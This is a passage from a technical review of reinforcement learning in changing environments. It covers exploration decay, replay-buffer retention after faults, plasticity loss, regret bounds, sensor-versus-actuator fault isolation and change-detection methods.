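| Driving up a hill | Weaker engine | −187.3 | −177.3 | −147.8 |
| Balancing a pendulum | Lighter cart | 945.0 | 984.1 | 860.1 |
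| Landing, discrete actions | Target pad switches | −280.6 | 14.3 | 24.1 |
| Landing, continuous actions | Target pad switches | −25.7 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Choosing a box | Correct box switches | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.1 |

Value decay improved the original method on every task. It had the best average rank of the six approaches in the study, but its lead was not statistically significant, and PPO did best on three tasks. The first three tasks change the machine itself, so only the other three count as environment shifts here.

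When Störck and colleagues kept the conditions fixed, value decay also improved results on every task except the box task. Better adaptation may therefore explain only part of the gains on the other five. The box task gives the clearest evidence that decay helps adaptation, because decay improved results there only when the correct box switched. Even so, a return of 1.6 is low when a fast, correct choice earns almost 10. The method also needs a way to draw realistic states. Störck and colleagues could generate any of the box task's 2,016 possible arrangements, but a robot with a camera has no list of possible states to draw from.

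Reactive exploration, the method that Steinparz and colleagues propose, responds to surprise instead of elapsed time. The agent learns to predict its next observation and its next reward, and it trains on a combined reward:

α · (observation error) + β · (reward error) + (1 − α − β) · (actual reward)

After a shift, the agent's predictions fail in the places that changed, so it earns extra reward for exploring them. The bonus fades as its predictions improve.

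The main test swapped the colours of the items and the background every 500,000 steps. Ordinary PPO failed under the new colours but recovered immediately when the old ones returned, so it had not forgotten its earlier skill. PPO with α = 0.85 and β = 0 adapted to the new colours. The bonus also helped when the experimenters rotated the agent's view by 90 degrees, although this is more like turning a camera than changing the world. The reported p-values are 3.4 × 10⁻¹² for the colours and 4.4 × 10⁻⁹ for the rotation. Both probably overstate the certainty, because the statistical tests compared many points in time from only five runs, and points from the same run are not independent.

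An agent can make prediction errors only in the places it visits. In the shortcut maze, an agent that keeps to its old path predicts everything correctly, so it receives no bonus for exploring elsewhere. Reactive exploration can speed up recovery from a change the agent has encountered, but finding an unnoticed improvement requires something like the Dyna-Q+ bonus, which grows the longer an action goes untried.

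### How fast a change an agent can follow

Theorists measure how much a world changes with a variation budget. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, use one budget for rewards and one for dynamics:

B_r = Σ max | r_next(s,a) − r_now(s,a) |

B_p = Σ max Σ | P_next(s'|s,a) − P_now(s'|s,a) |

In each line, the first sum is over time and the maximum is over all state-action pairs. The inner sum in the second line is over next states. If the probability that a door opens drops from 90% to 60%, the probabilities of the two outcomes each change by 0.3, so the shift adds 0.6 to B_p. Falling exploration adds nothing to either budget. The budgets count changes caused by a worn motor in the same way as changes caused by a wet floor.

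The agent's performance is measured by its dynamic regret:

Σ [ ρ*(t) − expected reward at step t ], summed over all steps t

Dynamic regret compares the agent's reward with ρ*(t), the best long-run average reward possible if the world stayed as it is at step t, so the standard changes with the world. *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* (2026) notes that dynamic regret is impossible to bound without additional structure. Suppose a coin toss before every step decides which of two actions earns 1 and which earns 0. No agent can average more than 0.5, but ρ*(t) is always 1.

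Cheung and colleagues analyse an agent that estimates the rewards and dynamics from its last W steps only. It then plans for the most favourable world that is consistent with those estimates. Their main theorem assumes the following:

- The world has S states, more than one, and an average of A actions per state, and the agent observes the state.
- Average rewards lie between 0 and 1.
- Changes do not depend on the agent's behaviour.
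- At every moment, some policy can take the agent from any state to any other in at most D steps on average.
- The agent knows the total number of steps T and both budgets.

With B = B_r + B_p, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the dynamic regret is with high probability at most

D · (B + 1)^(1/4) · S^(2/3) · A^(1/2) · T^(3/4)

Dividing the guarantee by T gives an average loss per step that grows with the fourth root of (B + 1)/T, roughly the rate of change. If the total change B grows more slowly than T, this loss shrinks towards zero over long runs. At a constant rate of change, the guaranteed loss per step levels off, and the world would have to change about 16 times more slowly to halve it. The best window is proportional to the square root of T/(B + 1), so it is about ten times as long if the world changes a hundred times more slowly.

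The theorem is more useful for these proportions than for actual numbers. For ten states, three actions, D = 5 and a million steps, the formula gives an average loss of about 1.3 per step even when B is close to zero, which is more than the largest possible loss of 1. Having to know the budgets is less of a restriction, because Cheung and colleagues also give a method that achieves the same bound without knowing them, by trying different windows and learning which yield the most reward.

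Cheung and colleagues also show that discarding old data isn't enough. An agent might, for example, move between two rooms with two buttons each. At any time, one button in each room takes the agent to the other room and the other button does nothing, and now and then the two swap roles. The agent can always change rooms in one step. But over a window of 400 steps, it might happen to press each button almost only while that button does nothing. In the first room, it might then record one success in 101 presses of one button and none in 99 presses of the other. From this it would estimate that leaving takes about a hundred steps, which was never true. Cheung and colleagues correct this by also considering transition probabilities somewhat further from the recorded averages than sampling error alone would justify. This extra optimism keeps the agent from treating the other room as too hard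 to reach.

For abrupt changes, the best-known guarantee used to be for MASTER (Wei and Luo, 2021), which restarts learning when it detects a change and doesn't need to know in advance how many changes will occur. In *DARLING*, Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026) report an error in MASTER's proof that they believe is irreparable. They also calculate that in their simplest tabular experiment, MASTER would need more than 10¹⁹ episodes before its change detector could trigger.

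The DARLING method sets aside occasional episodes in which the agent acts completely at random, and uses them only to test whether rewards or transitions have changed. When a test indicates a change, the agent discards what it has learned and starts again. The agent can therefore explore less during ordinary learning without losing its ability to detect changes.

Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that for every algorithm there is some problem with N abrupt changes on which its dynamic regret is at least of the order of

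√(S · A · H³ · N · T)

where T is now the number of episodes and H the number of steps in each. DARLING matches this limit apart from logarithms. The average loss per episode is thus proportional to the square root of N/T, and it halves if changes become four times rarer. In tests on ten simulated problems with 50,000 episodes each, DARLING earned more than all its competitors under abrupt changes, even when there were several hundred of them. It also did well under gradual ones.

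The matching guarantee assumes that changes are far enough apart for the tests to detect each one. It also assumes that random actions reach every state, at every step of an episode, with at least some minimum probability. DARLING did well even though almost all the experiments violated these conditions, so they may be stricter than necessary. But the second condition reflects a real difficulty, which also arises in the shortcut maze. If only one sequence of ten moves leads to the place that changed, and the agent chooses among four moves at each step, random actions follow that sequence in about one in a million episodes.

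## How the sources differ in their effect on learning

How much of its experience an agent should keep depends on what changed. DARLING discards everything it has learned whenever it detects a change. That makes sense if the change has made most of the agent's experience out of date, but it wastes data if little or none of that experience is out of date.

### What each change does to stored experience

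| What changes | What stays true in a stored transition | Consequence for replay |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration falls | Everything | Keep old data, which may be the only record of states the agent now rarely visits |
| New situations appear | Everything | Keep old data, but collect new data about the new situations |
| A sensor recodes its readings | The events, but in the old code | Translate the old readings, or drop them if the new code is unknown |
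| A sensor loses information | The events, but with more detail than new readings have | Remove the same detail from the old readings |
| An actuator weakens | The effect of each motion, but not of each command | Correct the old commands if the fault is known, otherwise drop them |
| The world's dynamics change | Transitions outside the affected area | Drop transitions from the affected area |
| The reward rule changes | The next state, but not the reward | Recalculate the rewards if the new rule is known |

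An agent that knows the fault can therefore correct some outdated transitions instead of deleting them. Suppose a motor accepts commands of up to 10 newtons and then loses half its force. A command of 8 newtons now produces the force that a command of 4 used to produce, so changing a stored 4 to an 8 makes the transition accurate again. Stored commands above 5 newtons would have to be changed to commands above the motor's 10-newton limit, so the agent has to drop those transitions.

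After a sensor goes dead, the agent can blank that sensor's channel in its old records to make them look like new ones. This works only if the agent still visits the hidden states in the same proportions as before, as the bell example showed.

Even an accurate transition may be of no direct use to an on-policy method such as PPO, which must estimate how well its current policy performs. In principle, the agent could weight each old action by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. If the old policy chose an action 10% of the time and the new one chooses it 95% of the time, the weight is 9.5. Over ten such steps, the weights multiply to about six billion, so a few old episodes would dominate the estimate. PPO avoids this problem by training only on data from its latest policy and discarding it after each round of updates.

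### How much old data to keep

Suppose an off-policy agent took 50,000 steps before a change and has taken 10,000 since. If it keeps every transition and samples uniformly, 10,000 of the 60,000 transitions it samples from, or about 17%, are new. A first-in-first-out buffer with a capacity of 10,000, which drops its oldest transition to make room for each new one, would hold only new data.

The small buffer works well when a change makes old data false. For example, suppose an action used to earn 1 and now earns 0, while an alternative always earns 0.5, and the agent has tried the action at the same rate in both periods. With the small buffer, the agent already values the action at 0. An agent that averages over all its data values it at 0.83 and will keep preferring it until new data make up half the buffer, which takes another 40,000 steps.

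After a sampling shift, the large buffer is better. Suppose ε falls from 1 to 0.01 at step 50,000 in the two-state world from earlier. The large buffer holds the full history, which includes about 12,500 examples of the rarest state-action pair. The small buffer holds only the last 10,000 steps, which include 0.25 examples on average, so it usually has none. A network that trains on the small buffer may therefore lose its estimate for that pair, even though the estimate was correct.

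A compromise is to draw each new transition five times as often as each old one, which makes half of every batch new. But this still trains the agent on false data after a real drift. If the agent can tell which transitions have become false, it is better to delete only those. Cossu and colleagues call the part of the input space that a drift affects the "influence zone". If a wet patch covers 5% of a track that the robot visits evenly, about 2,500 of the 50,000 old transitions are suspect. An agent that discards all 50,000 loses about 47,500 good ones.

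Cossu and colleagues also describe two research traditions, each suited to one side of this division. Streaming machine learning is designed to adapt quickly and usually discards past knowledge after a drift. Continual learning is designed to preserve that knowledge, and its methods generally assume that new data add to the old without contradicting them.

### Old data after damage to a leg

The same old data can help after one fault and do harm after another, even when both faults affect the same leg. Schoepp, Taghian and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Hardware Fault Tolerance in Machines with Reinforcement Learning Policy Gradient Algorithms*, trained SAC to run with the simulated four-legged Ant for three million steps and then damaged its right rear leg in one of four ways. They kept or replaced the network, and kept or emptied the replay buffer, which held up to a million transitions.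 The table shows average returns over 30 runs:

| Fault | Old network, right after the fault | Old network after 300,000 steps, buffer kept / emptied | New network after 300,000 steps, buffer kept / emptied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower leg broken but still attached | 5,643 | 5,842 / 4,627 | 3,860 / 2,235 |
| Hip moves only 10 degrees | 2,831 | 4,343 / 4,271 | 1,672 / 2,305 |
| Ankle moves only 5 degrees | 395 | 2,097 / 2,569 | 153 / 2,197 |
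| Half the lower leg missing | 44 | 1,751 / 2,312 | 846 / 1,754 |

The first column of results roughly shows how much of the old behaviour still works. When the broken part of the leg stayed attached, the robot ran almost normally, and its old data helped it adapt. When the ankle was nearly locked or half the lower leg was missing, the old gait failed and the old data slowed learning. After 300,000 steps, about 70% of the full buffer was still old data.

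The harm is clearest with a new network, which started with no learned skill. With the old network, the confidence intervals overlap in both the ankle and the missing lower leg cases, so those two differences are less certain.

Old data can also harm learning after they have left the buffer. With the restricted hip, the old network averaged 4,146 after three million steps when it started with the old buffer and 5,679 when it started with an empty one, even though the last old transition had left the buffer two million steps earlier. Igl and colleagues found a similar lasting effect of early data in image classifiers. But with half the lower leg missing, new networks that started with the old buffer eventually did better than those that started without it (5,416 against 4,722).

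PPO, which stores at most 4,096 transitions in this task and discards them after each update, performed about the same whether or not it kept its memory. But keeping its old network weights gave three to ten times the return of starting with new ones, measured after 300,000 steps. PPO eventually reached higher returns than SAC after most of the faults, but it learned more slowly. With the restricted ankle, it needed about 17.5 million steps to match what SAC achieved in two million.

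### A sensor fault and an actuator fault on one arm

Schoepp and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to move its gripper to random positions, and then introduced one of two faults. In the sensor fault, the shoulder's position sensor froze at −1.5 radians, which also falsified the gripper position that the system calculates from the joint angles. In the actuator fault, the elbow overshot every command by 0.05 radians, or about three degrees. Returns in this task are negative, and 0 is the best possible. In these runs, the agents kept their stored experience:

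| Method and fault | Old network, right after the fault | Old network after 50,000 steps | New network after 50,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, frozen sensor | −47.75 | −47.32 | −19.96 |
| PPO, slipping elbow | −2.04 | −0.78 | −0.67 |
| SAC, frozen sensor | −47.88 | −22.65 | −23.08 |
| SAC, slipping elbow | −2.99 | −0.85 | −1.27 |

The frozen sensor was far more damaging at first, and neither method came close to full recovery. A frozen sensor destroys information, whereas a constant overshoot of three degrees is easy to offset by commanding slightly less, so this result doesn't show that sensor faults are generally worse than actuator faults.

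More surprisingly, PPO learned almost nothing after the sensor fault when it kept its old network, but improved considerably with a new one. Low exploration may be the reason. Schoepp and colleagues describe the trained PPO policy on Ant as nearly deterministic, while SAC's objective keeps its policy more random. If the arm's PPO policy was also nearly deterministic, the arm may have varied its movements too little for PPO to learn what the new readings meant. Falling exploration would then have made the sensor fault much harder to recover from. A decayed learning rate can't be the reason, because Schoepp and colleagues reset it before training resumed. Testing the exploration explanation would require raising the old policy's randomness without changing anything else.

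### Five changes in one grid world

Wibowo and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had changed each of the five factors in the same environment during learning, so they ran one. An agent moved through a grid of 30 by 30 cells towards a fixed goal, avoiding ten obstacles and seeing only a window of cells around itself. They compared deep Q-learning with a replay buffer (DQN), PPO, and A2C, an on-policy method without PPO's limit on the size of policy updates. Training lasted 400 episodes, and after episode 250 one of the following changed:

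- **Sensors:** The contents of the window shifted by one cell in both directions, and cells that left one edge reappeared at the opposite edge.
- **Dynamics:** The obstacles, which had stood still, moved one cell at every step.
- **Starting position:** The agent started on the right side of the grid instead of at the bottom.
- **Rewards:** The reward for the goal fell from 10 to 1, the penalty for hitting an obstacle also fell from 10 to 1, and the cost of a move rose from 0.0001 to 0.1.
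- **Action choice:** The agent rounded its action values or preferences to fixed steps before choosing.

Just before the change, the success rates were 96% for DQN, 81% for A2C and 73% for PPO. Each cell below gives the average success rate after the change, the success rate at the end, and an adaptation score between 0 and 1. All are averages over five runs.

| Change | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
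| Sensors | 44% / 61% / 0.53 | 56% / 65% / 0.58 | 76% / 90% / 0.73 |
| Dynamics | 80% / 91% / 0.84 | 59% / 44% / 0.45 | 46% / 40% / 0.39 |
| Starting position | 55% / 48% / 0.45 | 72% / 81% / 0.72 | 59% / 62% / 0.57 |
| Rewards | 75% / 68% / 0.66 | 63% / 61% / 0.61 | 68% / 62% / 0.54 |
| Action choice | 87% / 77% / 0.76 | 82% / 78% / 0.74 | 81% / 83% / 0.78 |

No method was best throughout. By the adaptation score, DQN led after the changes in dynamics and rewards, A2C after the change in starting position, and PPO after the changes in sensors and action choice. DQN fell furthest after the sensor change, to a low of 17%. It took 128 episodes on average to reach a 90% success rate after that change and 91 after the change in dynamics. (These averages count runs that never reached 90% as 150 episodes and runs that needed no recovery as 0.)

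The accuracy of old data alone doesn't explain these results. DQN relies on old transitions, yet it recovered best from the change in dynamics, possibly because the influence zone was small. Ten obstacles occupy about 1% of the grid, so most of the stored moves were still accurate.

The new starting position left every stored move accurate, but it hurt DQN badly, possibly because few of those moves came from the right side of the grid. The agent's limited view probably also contributed, because an empty window looks the same everywhere. The best move at an empty window might be up if the agent is at the bottom of the grid, but left if it is on the right side. As in the bell example, a change in where the agent spends its time can change the correct value of an action for a given reading.

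The sensor change only changed how the window was encoded, so relearning could in principle restore full performance. DQN's replay buffer still contained readings in the old encoding, which may have slowed it down. But A2C, which has no replay buffer, also fell sharply, to 33%, so old data can't be the whole explanation. PPO was still improving before the change, so part of its later rise would probably have happened without it.

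The success rate is also hard to interpret after the reward change. With a penalty of 0.1 per move and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, any trip of more than ten moves earns a negative total reward. An agent may therefore have reached the goal less often because it had adapted to the new rewards.

The adaptation score has problems too. It is calculated as

score = √(F · E) / [ 1 + (T/150) · (1 − G) · (1 − E) ]

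where E is the success rate at the end, T the number of episodes until recovery and G the gain from the lowest point to the end. F is the average success rate after the change, adjusted towards the average before it:

F = after + [ (1 − after) / (2 − after) ] · (before − after)

Suppose two agents both average 50% after the change, but one averaged 90% before it and the other 50%. Their values of F are 0.63 and 0.50, so the agent that lost 40 points gets the higher score if everything else is equal. This favours DQN, which had the highest success rate before every change.

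Wibowo and colleagues measure the immediate impact of each change as the difference between the last performance value before it and the first one after it. But each value is a moving average over 50 episodes, so the first value after a change includes only one new episode. Even an agent that failed completely after the change would show an immediate loss of at most two percentage points. The later success rates are more informative, although they varied widely between runs, and several differences between methods are small compared with that variation.

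### Equal noise and unequal severity

Comparing sources fairly requires some way of making the changes equally severe, and using the same number for each does not achieve this. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, present a benchmark that can disturb an agent's observations, actions, rewards or environment. In one experiment they trained PPO on HalfCheetah without noise, froze the policy and then added random noise to what it saw or did. Wibowo and colleagues list these returns:

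| Standard deviation of the noise | Noise on observations | Noise on actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,751 | 5,751 |
| 0.10 | 901 | 3,790 |
| 0.15 | 616 | 3,072 |

Noise of 0.10 reduced the policy's return by 84% when added to observations and by 34% when added to actions. But the two noise levels aren't equivalent, because HalfCheetah's observations mix angles, heights and speeds, while its actions are motor commands between −1 and 1. Measuring height in centimetres instead of metres, for example, would make noise of 0.10 on that reading a hundred times smaller physically.

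The number of noisy signals also differs, since HalfCheetah has 17 observations and six motors. Suppose a policy sets a motor command by adding up all 17 readings, each with a weight of 1. Independent errors of 0.10 in the readings then produce an error of 0.10 × √17 = 0.41 in the command, about four times the direct action noise. A real policy's weights could make this error larger or smaller.

Testing a frozen policy can measure the immediate harm from a disturbance, but not how well an agent adapts to it. For the delivery robot with the broken contact sensor, this test would show the full loss, but not that relearning can recover two thirds of it. Two faults that cause the same immediate harm could therefore require very different amounts of relearning.

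Gu and colleagues also found that agents exposed to the noise throughout training coped better than agents that met it only afterwards. The noise had constant properties from the first step, so this still doesn't test adaptation to change. In their reward-noise tests, PPO trained with noise of 0.10 and evaluated without it scored 6,812, more than the policy trained without noise. This suggests that some noise can help training, but it doesn't show how an agent responds when its rewards change.

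The type of disturbance can reverse the ranking of methods. Wibowo and colleagues compare frozen image-based policies on robot-hand tasks from the RL-ViGen benchmark. Strong changes in colour reduced the success rate of one method, PIE-G, from 86% to 60%, and that of another, SGQN, from 89% to 32%. Strong changes in camera position reduced PIE-G's success rate to 16%, but SGQN's only to 51%.

### Whether to keep the old network

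After a change, an agent still has its old network as well as its old data. Juliani and Ash isolated the network's effect by using PPO, which doesn't store transitions long-term. Their agents collected blue jewels and avoided red ones in small mazes over ten rounds, starting with 100 mazes. Between rounds, the experimenters rearranged the input image, replaced all the mazes, or added 100 new ones. One agent kept its network throughout, and another started each round with a new network.

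When the images or the mazes changed completely, the agent that kept its network did clearly worse. This is surprising for the mazes, because the same random generator produced the old and new ones, so the old network had already trained on the same kind of maze. When the set of mazes grew, the old network helped the agent on the mazes it trained on but reduced its performance on unseen ones. This agrees with what Igl and colleagues found for classifiers trained on a growing dataset.

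The best remedy also depended on the change. CReLU, which passes on both the positive and the negative part of each signal in the network, prevented the loss for replaced and growing sets of mazes but not for rearranged images. ReDo, which reinitialises inactive units, did worse than no remedy when the set grew, because it threw away useful learning. The most reliable method moved every weight slightly towards a new random starting value at each update:

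new weight = (1 − β) · current weight + β · random initial value, with β = 0.000001

Without any learning signal, a weight would keep about 37% of its original value after a million updates. The method worked best with layer normalisation. It also improved an agent's score in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent sees one room at a time and reaches more rooms as it improves. The game never changes, so this is a sampling shift in which the agent encounters a growing range of situations.

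In a later survey, Klein and colleagues also favour general regularisation. They describe how unstable gradients can make a network's weights grow, which fits Juliani and Ash's finding that larger weights were associated with greater plasticity loss. They add that plasticity loss can be severe even in a stationary environment, so an experiment on a hardware fault or a new environment needs a control run without the change. Otherwise, researchers may attribute to the change a loss that would have occurred anyway.

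An agent can also erase only part of its network. Haj Yahmed, Bouchoucha and colleagues (2023), in *An Intentional Forgetting-Driven Self-Healing Method For Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems*, assumed that an agent's most active units hold its main skills and that the least active hold habits suited only to the original environment. After the physics change, their method resets the least active units in each layer to small random weights and continues training.

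In tests on three simple control tasks with DQN, SAC and PPO, partial erasure reduced recovery time by 18.74% on average compared with ordinary continued training. It also solved 19.63% of the changed environments that ordinary training could not. In one task, a car had to climb a hill after its engine force rose by 20% and gravity by 60%. DQN recovered in 185 episodes with partial erasure and in 236 without it. The method is a poor fit for a sampling shift, because a rarely active unit may hold what the agent knows about a rarely visited state.

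For PPO, the evidence so far suggests keeping the network after a mechanical fault and replacing it after a severe change in the readings. Schoepp and colleagues' tests with leg faults and a frozen sensor fit this pattern, as do Juliani and Ash's tests with rearranged images. In the grid world, however, PPO recovered well with its old network after its view shifted by one cell, so a mild change in the readings may not justify replacing the network. SAC did about equally well with an old and a new network after the sensor fault, so this advice may not apply to other methods.

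### Missing comparisons

None of these studies compared exploration decay with a hardware fault in the same experiment. In the grid world, rounding changed the choice of actions, not a change in exploration. Bagus and Gepperth changed exploration and the track at the same time in their racetrack experiment.

The line-following robot would be a suitable test case. Experimenters could let ε fall or hold it constant, and combine each option with a slipped camera, a weakened motor, a new curve or no change at all. With a large and a small replay buffer for each combination, this would give 16 conditions, or 160 runs at ten runs each. The runs without a fault would show the effect of falling exploration alone. The experimenters could then calculate

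interaction = loss from the fault when ε falls − loss from the fault when ε stays constant

A positive value would mean that low exploration makes recovery harder, which is the suspected reason PPO failed with the frozen sensor. All evaluations would have to use the same ε, because random actions reduce the reward directly.

Matching the severity of the changes would be harder. Experimenters could adjust the camera slip and the motor fault until each reduced a frozen policy's reward by the same fraction. This doesn't work for exploration decay, because a frozen greedy policy loses no reward when ε falls. Experimenters could instead measure how far the visitation distribution moves. In the two-state world, a fall in ε from 1 to 0.1 moves it by a total variation distance of 0.65. A fault could produce a shift of the same size, but it would also make some stored transitions false, and experimenters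 could then measure the additional harm those transitions do.

Studies also need to compare the sources directly under slow changes and after repairs. The grid-world changes and the faults in Schoepp and colleagues' study were sudden and permanent, so they can't show which source does the most harm when it develops over months, or whether an agent that has adapted to a fault still performs well after the repair.

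## Can the agent tell which source has changed?

Correcting old data after a fault requires knowing which part failed. The agent can't always tell this from its own records, because a faulty sensor and a faulty motor can produce identical readings.

### Two faults with the same readings

Suppose a robot moves along a rail. A command a changes its position s by k·a, where k is the gain of the actuator, and its position sensor shows o = g·s, where g is the gain of the sensor. Both gains are 1 in a healthy robot. After one move,

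s' = s + k·a

o' = g·s' = o + g·k·a

The agent knows o, a and o', so it can estimate only the product g·k. If either gain falls to 0.8 while the other stays at 1, the product is 0.8, and more data of this kind won't reveal which gain fell. The true positions do differ. Starting from position 0, with a target at position 10:

| | Weak sensor (g = 0.8) | Weak motor (k = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading after a command of 10 | 8 | 8 |
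| True position after that command | 10 | 8 |
| Command needed for a reading of 10 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| True position at a reading of 10 | 12.5 | 10 |

An agent that learns to command 12.5 corrects for the weak motor. If the sensor is weak instead, the old command of 10 still takes the robot to the right place, and the new one takes it 2.5 too far.

A reward based on the true position, such as −|s − 10|, distinguishes the two cases. At a reading of 10, the robot receives −2.5 with the weak sensor and 0 with the weak motor, whereas a reward calculated from the faulty reading is 0 in both cases. A second, healthy position sensor would also distinguish them, because it would show 12.5 with the weak sensor and 10 with the weak motor, but it has to be independent of the first. Shanghai AI Laboratory's monograph *Physical AI* (2026) warns that estimates based on the same wrong calibration may agree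 and still be wrong.

Other evidence can show whether the sensor or the motor has weakened. If the robot is parked at 10 when the sensor suddenly weakens, the reading drops to 8 without any command, while a weakened motor has no effect until the next move. A wall at position 100 would also help, as it did in the corridor, because the robot would hit it at a reading of 80 with the weak sensor and 100 with the weak motor.

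Engineers call finding the faulty part "fault isolation". Like the example, *Data-Driven Probabilistic Fault Detection and Identification via Density Flow Matching* (2026) describes sensor and actuator faults as gains between 0 (complete failure) and 1 (normal operation). According to *Output behavior equivalence and simultaneous subspace identification of systems and faults* (2025), most methods that estimate faults from data assume in advance where the fault lies, such as in the sensors or actuators. The paper's own method makes no such assumption and returns all the simplest fault descriptions that could explain the data.

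*Geometric Fault Identification via Mirror Descent Learning* (2026) proves a condition under which no fixed linear combination of the measurements can isolate a fault. A fault pushes the sensor outputs and their rates of change in certain directions, and the condition holds when these overlap with the directions the method must distinguish them from. The result applies to one state at a time, so moving to another state may help.

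### The mirrored camera

Two simultaneous changes can also hide each other. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent starts on the left with probability 0.7, and its camera correctly shows which side it is on. Later, the probability drops to 0.3 and the camera shows a mirror image. The agent now starts on the right in 70% of episodes, but the camera shows that side as the left, so it still sees "left" at the start of 70% of episodes.

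A reading of "left" used to mean left and now means right, so the pairing of position and reading has changed completely. The agent sees only the reading, but it can detect the change when it moves, because a move to the left now shifts its view the wrong way.

Even then, the agent can't tell what changed. Reversed steering, with a normal camera and the old starting positions, would produce the same data. The agent would still see "left" at the start of 70% of episodes, and every move would go the wrong way in the image. In the rail example, the mirrored camera would be a sensor gain of −1 and the reversed steering an actuator gain of −1. Wibowo and colleagues leave open how to identify the changed mechanism from data, and note that a fall in performance does not prove that any mechanism changed.

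### New territory or a changed world

Many agents monitor their error in predicting the next state. A rising error can mean that the world has changed or that the agent has reached a region it doesn't know well.

For example, a robot has always driven at one metre per second, where it needs half a metre to stop. Its model assumes that stopping distance is proportional to speed, but the distance actually grows with the square of speed. When the robot first drives at two metres per second, the model predicts one metre and the robot needs two, even though nothing in the world has changed. If the floor then gets wet and the robot needs a full metre to stop from its usual speed, the model is wrong again, this time because the floor has changed.

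For a model that has stopped learning, the change in average error splits into two sums over state-action pairs:

Σ (d_new − d_old) · e_old + Σ d_new · (e_new − e_old)

Here d is a pair's share of the data and e is its expected prediction error. The left sum measures the effect of visiting different pairs, and the right sum measures the effect of changed errors at the same pairs. Suppose the error is 0.1 in familiar places and 1.0 in unfamiliar ones. If the share of unfamiliar places rises from 1% to 20%, the average error rises from 0.109 to 0.28 even though the environment hasn't changed.

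The agent can make the split only for pairs it tried before the suspected change. For any other pair, e_old is unknown, so the agent can't tell whether a surprising result is new.

The detector in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting with Physics-Indexed Specialist Memory* (Vicco Zarate and Vicco, 2026) tests whether an alarm was caused by a change or by the agent reaching states the old model doesn't cover. After an alarm, it collects 50 more transitions, fits a new model to them, and compares how well the old and new models explain them. If the old model gives the transitions at least about 14% as much probability per step as the new one, on a geometric average, the detector attributes the alarm to uncovered states and adds the transitions to the old model. Otherwise it declares a change.

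This worked fairly well on the pole-balancing task CartPole, where the detector met all its accuracy targets in 26 of 30 runs. It did not meet them all in any run on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Each HalfCheetah run contained two real changes in gravity, friction and wind, but the detector confirmed 26.3 changes on average, 24.5 of them false. The robot's gait changed every four episodes, and the detector may have counted these as changes in physics. Gait changes can't explain all the false detections, though, because the detector still confirmed 16.2 changes when the robot used a single gait throughout. Vicco Zarate and Vicco suggest that their linear model may be too simple for a body that repeatedly hits the ground.

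### Tests that separate the causes

An agent or its operator can run an experiment instead of waiting for more evidence.

| Test | What it can show | Cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the policy and ε | If the data keep changing, learning is not the only cause | The agent can't improve during the test | The visitation distribution has had time to settle |
| Restore the old ε | If the old statistics return, falling exploration caused the change | More random actions, so less reward | Nothing else changes during the test |
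| Repeat a fixed action sequence | A different response means the hardware or the world has changed | Test time and a reset | Every test starts from the same state |
| Revisit well-known states | A higher error there points to a real change | Travel time, lost reward and some risk | The agent can still recognise those states |
| Compare errors at matched state-action pairs | The same, from data the agent already has | Storage and many samples | Both periods contain the same pairs and hidden conditions |

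Restoring ε is useful when hidden states make falling exploration look like a change in the dynamics. In the bell example, the success rate would return from 0.82 to 0.50.

To solve their problem with HalfCheetah, Vicco Zarate and Vicco had their agent reset the simulator at the end of each episode and play the same 64 actions, a sequence they call a "chirp". The agent then measured how strongly each sensor reading fluctuated at different frequencies and compared the results with those of earlier chirps. Since the actions are always the same, learning cannot affect the response. This method met the targets in 29 of 30 runs and detected every change after one episode.

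The chirp takes up 6.4% of an episode's steps and needs a reset, which may not be possible for a robot in service. The choice of actions also matters a great deal, since simple sine waves and single impulses never met the targets. The chirp was less accurate once the agent was learning, when it confirmed an average of 3.9 changes in training runs that contained two.

Revisiting a familiar state requires a working sensor, because after a camera slip the same reading belongs to a different place.

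Matched comparisons can need a lot of data. If an action's success rate falls from 90% to 60%, detecting the change at a 5% significance level and 80% power takes about 30 attempts before the change and 30 after it. A fall from 90% to 85% takes about 680 in each period. Falling exploration makes other changes harder to diagnose because the agent collects this data more slowly. With two actions and an ε of 0.01, the agent tries the lower-rated action once in 200 visits, so 30 attempts take about 6,000 visits.

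A related approach is to choose actions that make a suspected fault easier to see. Kong, McMahon and Lahijanian (2025), in *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification*, give the example of a driver who taps the brakes lightly to expose a fault that normal driving hides. They also show that a method that only observes can become reliable as data accumulate, even if the real fault is not among the faults it considers. This requires commands that vary enough, which a nearly deterministic policy may not provide.

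None of the tests in the table would distinguish the weak sensor from the weak motor on the rail, because both respond the same way to every command sequence. Telling them apart takes an independent measurement, such as one made with a tape measure along the rail. To tell a weak motor from a slippery floor, an operator could lift the robot and measure how fast its wheels turn in the air. Shanghai AI Laboratory recommends comparing images, joint positions, motor currents, temperatures and commands from the same moment. A robot finger may stop because of an obstacle, a current limit, overheating or lost communication, and measurements taken after the hand has withdrawn may no longer show which it was.

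### Automatic change detectors

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a method from the 1950s for detecting small but lasting changes. It adds up the amount by which an error e exceeds its normal level:

C(t) = max(0, C(t−1) + e(t) − ν − c)

Here ν is the normal average error and c is a small allowance for noise. The detector raises an alarm when C passes a threshold. With ν = 1, c = 0.2 and a threshold of 5, a sudden rise in the error to 1.5 adds 0.3 to C per step and triggers an alarm after 17 steps. If the error instead grows by 0.005 per step, the alarm comes after 85 steps. A lasting error of 1.1 is within the allowance and, without noise, never triggers an alarm.

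The normal level ν has to stay fixed. A detector that uses a running average, like the fine-tuning trigger for Domberg and Schildbach's damaged walker, can miss slow wear because the average rises along with the error.

Another kind of detector uses a world model made up of several neural networks. Each network predicts the next state from the current state and command, and the detector measures how far the actual next state is from the closest prediction. Context detection keeps a separate model for each set of conditions. The agent identifies its current conditions by finding the model that predicts best, so it can reuse an old policy when earlier conditions return, for example after a repair.

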